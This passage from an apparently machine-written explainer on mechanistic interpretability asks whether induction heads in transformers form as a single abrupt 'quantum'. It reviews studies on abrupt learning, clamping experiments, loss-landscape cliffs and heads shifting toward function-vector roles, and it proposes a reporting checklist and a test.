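Model size can change how many tokens induction improves, even though the number of opportunities stays the same. Without induction, a small model might have a loss of 5 nats on a surname, while a large model that learned the person's name in training might have a loss of 1.3. If induction brings both down to about 1 nat, the improvement passes a 0.5-nat threshold only in the small model. The share of tokens that induction improves in a two-layer model may therefore overstate the share in a large one, even if the large model's induction heads are just as good. Larger models may also do more fuzzy matching, which would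 raise their share. Without ablations that record token losses in large models, there is no good way to tell which effect is bigger.

### A checklist for reporting a count

1. Name the text, tokenizer, context length, model and snapshots, and say how duplicates were handled.
2. Give the counting rule and the threshold in nats, with a false positive rate measured from snapshots close together.
3. List improved and worsened tokens separately, not just the difference.
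4. Report both the share of tokens and the gain in nats, and measure the gain on snapshots that played no part in choosing the tokens.
5. Show the same figures for matched controls and for a one-layer model.
6. If heads were removed, say how they were chosen, what replaced their output, and what happened when as many random heads were removed.
7. Break the result down by position in the context and by length of match.
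8. Repeat the count in several training runs and give the range.

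## Is induction one skill learned all at once?

Even a carefully checked count of the tokens that induction improves depends on what "induction" means, because a skill learned in parts improves a different share of tokens at each stage.

Calling induction a quantum implies that it forms abruptly, that it is a single unit, and that a model either has it or doesn't. Evidence for one of these claims is easy to mistake for evidence for the others. A model could abruptly learn five unrelated skills within the same thousand updates, or learn one skill slowly over a whole run.

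### How abrupt the change is

The most direct evidence that induction is learned abruptly comes from the prefix-matching score, which is the average attention, from 0 to 1, that a head gives to the right earlier token in a repeated random sequence. Olsson and colleagues found that in models with more than one layer, this score climbed steeply in the same window of training as the change in the in-context learning score.

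The climb was steep but not instantaneous. In the small models, it happened over a window of about 2,000 updates that included about 40 snapshots, so gaps between snapshots can't have created the jump. Single heads may have formed faster.

The choice of score doesn't explain the abrupt change either. Aoyama and colleagues compared four measures in one 125-million-parameter model: attention to the right token, the attention head's contribution to that token's logit, the model's accuracy, and the correct token's average rank among all 50,257 in the vocabulary. All four changed sharply at about the same time, though accuracy lagged slightly because it only counts the correct token when it ranks first. The timing varied little across three random seeds. Longer contexts and more repetition make the change steeper, so its abruptness is a matter of degree.

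The altered architecture that makes induction easier, which Olsson and colleagues call "smeared keys", links the jump to induction more firmly. A head decides where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one. With smeared keys, the key at position j becomes

k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. When s is near 0, the key at "Vance" is really the key of the "Nora" before it, so a head can find the right position without a previous-token head.

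With the smeared-key change, the rise in in-context learning appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in two-layer ones. This fits the simpler prediction that the rise follows the formation of induction heads. If the heads were only one of several causes, the change might have moved only part of the rise earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that intervening on formation is so useful because removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that point, not that the head's formation produced the ability. However, Olsson and colleagues trained smeared-key models with only one or two layers, and they rate this evidence as weak for large models.

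*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tested whether the sudden jump in induction scores had an equally sudden cause in the training data by estimating which training samples most influenced the induction heads. These samples were spread evenly through training. Influential samples from well before or after the jump also worked when the researchers moved them into the 100 steps where the heads emerged. The heads kept developing even with 95% of the samples in that window masked. The paper therefore describes the jump as a steady accumulation that eventually crosses a threshold.

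### Progress that the loss doesn't show

A flat loss curve can hide steady learning. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied networks learning a single sparse parity, the same kind of odd-or-even problem as the subtasks in multitask sparse parity. The network has to discover which few bits matter. Its error stays at chance for a long time, then drops quickly.

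Barak and colleagues show mathematically that the gradient contains a weak signal favouring the relevant bits from the beginning. Training amplifies this signal steadily, but the error barely moves until the signal is strong. In an idealised network, the error stays at or above 49% for almost all the time before success. Their experiments also give evidence against the idea that the network searches at random until it finds the right bits. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any other, so some runs should succeed early, but none did in a million trials. The time to solution also depended mostly on the initial weights and much less on which examples the network saw.

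In two of the wider networks, which used polynomial activation functions, the error began falling immediately and roughly linearly, so the plateau isn't inherent in the task.

This complicates the usual contrast between quanta and gradual learning. Michaud and his co-authors illustrated their theory with 500 such problems, so even the clearest examples of quanta probably involve gradual change in the weights. Induction can therefore make hidden progress and still be called a quantum, if the term refers only to sudden drops in loss, but that progress counts against the idea that nothing relevant happens before the drop.

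### Why the parts produce a jump together

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used experiments to break down how induction forms. They trained two-layer transformers without MLP layers on a small artificial task. Each sequence shows two handwritten characters with randomly chosen labels, then another character from one of the two classes, which the model has to label. Because the labels change from sequence to sequence, memorising them doesn't help.

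The model first learned to split its probability evenly between the two labels in the context, which gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The loss plateaued there, then fell almost to zero as induction heads formed. Singh and colleagues then repeated the training while holding some of the model's internal activity at its ideal value from the start, a method they call clamping. If the remaining parts still had to develop together, the plateau and sudden drop should remain.

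| What they supplied from the start | How the model learned the rest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The full output of the previous-token layer | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token layer and copying | A nearly smooth curve |
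| The whole matching operation, including the previous-token layer | A smooth curve with no plateau |

From this they identified three interacting parts: the previous-token layer, the matching in the second layer, and the copying. When they supplied enough of these parts, the jump disappeared. Adding more character classes slowed the learning of matching, adding more labels slowed the learning of copying, and either change delayed the phase change.

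A simple calculation shows how parts that improve gradually can combine to produce a jump. Suppose success depends on the product of three numbers, a, b and c, which training raises until the product is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then increases a at a rate proportional to (1 − abc) × bc. This is about 0.01 when all three numbers are 0.1, and 0.22, or 22 times as large, when all three have reached 0.5. Each number grows slowly while the others are small, and growth in any of them speeds up the rest.

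Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reached a similar conclusion from the shape of the loss landscape, which describes how the loss varies with the weights. The task was again to label an item using examples in the context. Reddy reduced the induction circuit to two parameters: r, which sets how strongly each token attends to the one before it, and m, which sets how strongly the final item responds to a match. With N labelled examples in the context, a simplified version of the model gives

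y = m × e^r / (e^r + N)

attention to the correct label = e^y / (e^y + 2N)

One exponential sits inside another. Putting in numbers for eight examples shows the effect:

| r | m | Attention to the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6% |
| 5 | 0 | 6% |
| 0 | 5 | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 88% |

Either parameter alone has almost no effect. Reddy describes the result as a cliff in the loss landscape, which training approaches slowly before the loss drops suddenly.

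In Reddy's experiments, learning a simpler skill brought the model to the point where it suddenly learned induction. Each context contained 8 of the 32 possible labels, and the model first learned to guess among those 8. When Reddy removed this stage by putting every possible label in every context, only two of six runs learned induction, and the other four settled on a worse solution. Reddy points out that language models may not need this preparation, because many use the same table to read tokens in and to predict them.

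These experiments explain how loss can drop abruptly without any single abrupt cause. But both tasks give the model few ways to lower its loss other than induction, while a language model has many others as the circuit forms. Nobody has yet clamped the parts of induction while training a language model on ordinary text.

One part of the induction circuit may also undergo a stricter kind of jump, in which the best solution switches abruptly as training data increases. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) analyses a single attention layer that learns to copy the previous token, the first step of induction. With standard softmax attention and little data, the best solution spreads attention evenly over the context. As data increases, a second solution that attends to the previous token becomes equally good and then better. The switch happens at about 300 training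 examples with a sudden drop in loss, which physicists call a first-order transition. In the simpler linear form of attention, the previous-token pattern emerges gradually.

This jump happens as the amount of data grows, which differs from a jump during one training run. The theory identifies the most probable solution for a given amount of data, whether or not training reaches it, although ordinary training showed the transition too. A model with ample data could still approach the new solution gradually, so the theory is compatible with the smooth parts that Singh and colleagues describe.

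### One unit or several

The best argument for treating induction as one skill is that the same heads handle several forms of it. Olsson and colleagues examined three heads in their 13-billion-parameter model:

| What the head did on meaningful text | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Copied repeated phrases word for word | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Matched words with their translations | 0.85 | 0.20 |
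| Matched lines that followed the same pattern | 0.94 | 0.69 |

All three heads counted as induction heads on random tokens. The third was also tested on lines of invented text built from four templates, with each line followed by a number identifying its template. On a range of similar problems, it gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. One general procedure could cover all these cases: find something similar earlier in the text and use what followed it. Exact copying would be the special case where "similar" means "identical". Redwood's finding that induction heads search with several recent tokens also fits, since a longer match is a more specific form of similarity.

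These heads are hand-picked examples, though, and sharing a head doesn't prove that two behaviours are one skill. The translation head's low copying score suggests that later layers do much of the translating. A model could learn those later steps long after it learned to copy.

Counting induction heads also doesn't establish whether induction is one skill. All eight second-layer heads in the model that Singh and colleagues studied showed some induction behaviour. The model reached 98% accuracy with only the strongest of these heads, and the same accuracy with only the other seven. Any of the eight could learn the task when it was the only second-layer head available during training, but more slowly. The heads look like redundant copies of one skill. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) follows a 3-billion-parameter model in which heads were literally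 copied, because it started with four layers and grew by duplicating layers during training. Its twelve strongest induction heads at the end can be traced back to four early ones.

Induction heads in the same model can come to differ. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* compares the two induction heads of a small two-layer model using an estimate of how precisely a head's weights must be set to keep the loss low. At the end of training, the two heads scored nearly the same on general text, but one scored much higher on computer code. Ablations supported this difference, as removing that head did the most damage to the model's predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. The two heads' contributions to in-context learning also developed at different times.

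This is a problem for treating induction as a single quantum with a single learning time. The heads could still be applying the same procedure to different kinds of text. But if one head mostly improves predictions on code and the other on prose, each would have its own use frequency. QDG can't resolve this because it grouped induction tokens poorly, for reasons that remain unclear.

### Heads that change roles

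Some heads stop doing induction altogether. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task a prompt demonstrates, such as "give the opposite of this word". To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the task was no longer clear, replaced one head's output with its average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

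Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score in 12 models. They found no overlap in seven models and 5% to 15% overlap in the other five. However, function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90% to 95% of all heads, which suggests a connection between the two groups.

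Some function-vector heads may develop from induction heads. In seven Pythia models, induction scores rose sharply at around step 1,000 of 143,000, then levelled off or declined slightly. Function-vector scores began to rise at around step 16,000 and kept growing gradually. Many heads that ended up as strong function-vector heads had earlier been strong induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their new role developed. No heads changed in the opposite direction. However, the study used only eight snapshots per model, so it can't show exactly how a head makes the change.

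Yin and Steinhardt offer two possible explanations. Induction may be an early step toward a more useful mechanism that later replaces it in some heads. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores fall because their attention now serves several purposes. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the ablations, in which removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still substantially reduced few-shot accuracy. The first doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never showed much induction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

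A skill and the heads that perform it can change separately during training, which matters for the quantum hypothesis. A model can keep its ability to copy while individual heads take on other functions. Removing the same heads at step 2,000 and at step 100,000 could therefore affect quite different tokens, even if the model's overall use of induction has hardly changed.

### Present or absent

The claim that a model either has induction or lacks it is the weakest of the three, because it hides differences in degree. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that their scores for individual heads form a continuum, though some heads clearly stand out. Aoyama and colleagues also found differences between models. For example, after a billion training tokens, models trained with larger batches had weaker induction heads.

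Behaviour can still be nearly all-or-nothing on a particular task, such as the copying task that Baherwani and colleagues studied. Such tests have one correct answer, which the repeated sequence reveals. In ordinary text, the evidence from an earlier pair is often weak or misleading, and a model can keep learning when to rely on it long after it has learned to copy. Training without the loss on repeated bigrams also reduced a model's copying ability but did not eliminate it.

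### Where copying comes in the learning order

Even if induction is a discrete skill, it might not be the first thing a model learns. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* proposes an "implicit curriculum", in which models acquire skills in a stable order and learn simple ones before the combinations that depend on them. The paper tests models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 tasks. The models learned copying first, then many simple operations on strings of letters. Next they learned to extract facts from a passage and work out what a pronoun refers to, then logic and simple world knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and models usually learned combined tasks after their components.

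This fits the prediction that models learn widely used skills early, but it doesn't show that copying was learned in a jump. The snapshots were about 20 billion tokens apart, and the whole phase change Olsson and colleagues observed was over by 5 billion tokens. The consistent order also appeared only when the researchers defined learning as reaching a fixed accuracy, not when they used a fraction of each model's best performance.

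Copying comes first among these tasks, but models learn a good deal before it. The tasks test abilities such as changing a verb's form or naming a capital city, not the prediction of common word sequences. The two-layer models used to study head specialisation learned word pairs first, then longer sequences, and then developed previous-token heads, followed by induction heads.

### The weak quanta hypothesis

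Michaud has become more cautious since the 2023 theory. In the 2026 essay that suggested induction as the first quantum, Michaud favours a "weak" quanta hypothesis, in which some of the skills that networks learn are discrete but others may not be. Michaud admits that no clean experiment could yet refute the strong version, in which everything a network learns breaks down into quanta.

The strong version is hard to test because it can accommodate almost any learning curve. A sharp drop looks like one quantum, and a smooth decline can always be attributed to many small ones. Without an independent way to identify the quanta, more smooth curves won't settle the question.

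The weak version is easier to defend, but it explains much less than the original theory. The derivation of the scaling law assumes that all the loss above the floor comes from quanta. If quanta account for only part of that loss, their frequencies no longer determine the exponent, and the exponent can't be used to predict induction's share of tokens. Induction could still be a quantum, but the 7.9% figure would have no basis.

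For a single named skill, the question can at least be made testable. Take tokens that complete rare pairs from earlier in the context, so that the model has few other ways to predict them, and express each token's improvement at every snapshot as a fraction of its eventual improvement. Now suppose that the average reaches one half during the phase change. The individual tokens could produce that average in different ways:

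- If induction strengthens gradually as one skill, most tokens should be about halfway.
- If it consists of several all-or-nothing skills, some tokens should have improved fully and others hardly at all.
- If it is one all-or-nothing skill, the average should pass through one half almost instantly, and few snapshots should catch it there.

Noise would obscure these patterns, as would tokens that the model can predict correctly in more than one way, so the test needs to average over neighbouring snapshots and include a one-layer model for comparison. The small models that Olsson and colleagues trained should have enough snapshots in the relevant window for this test.
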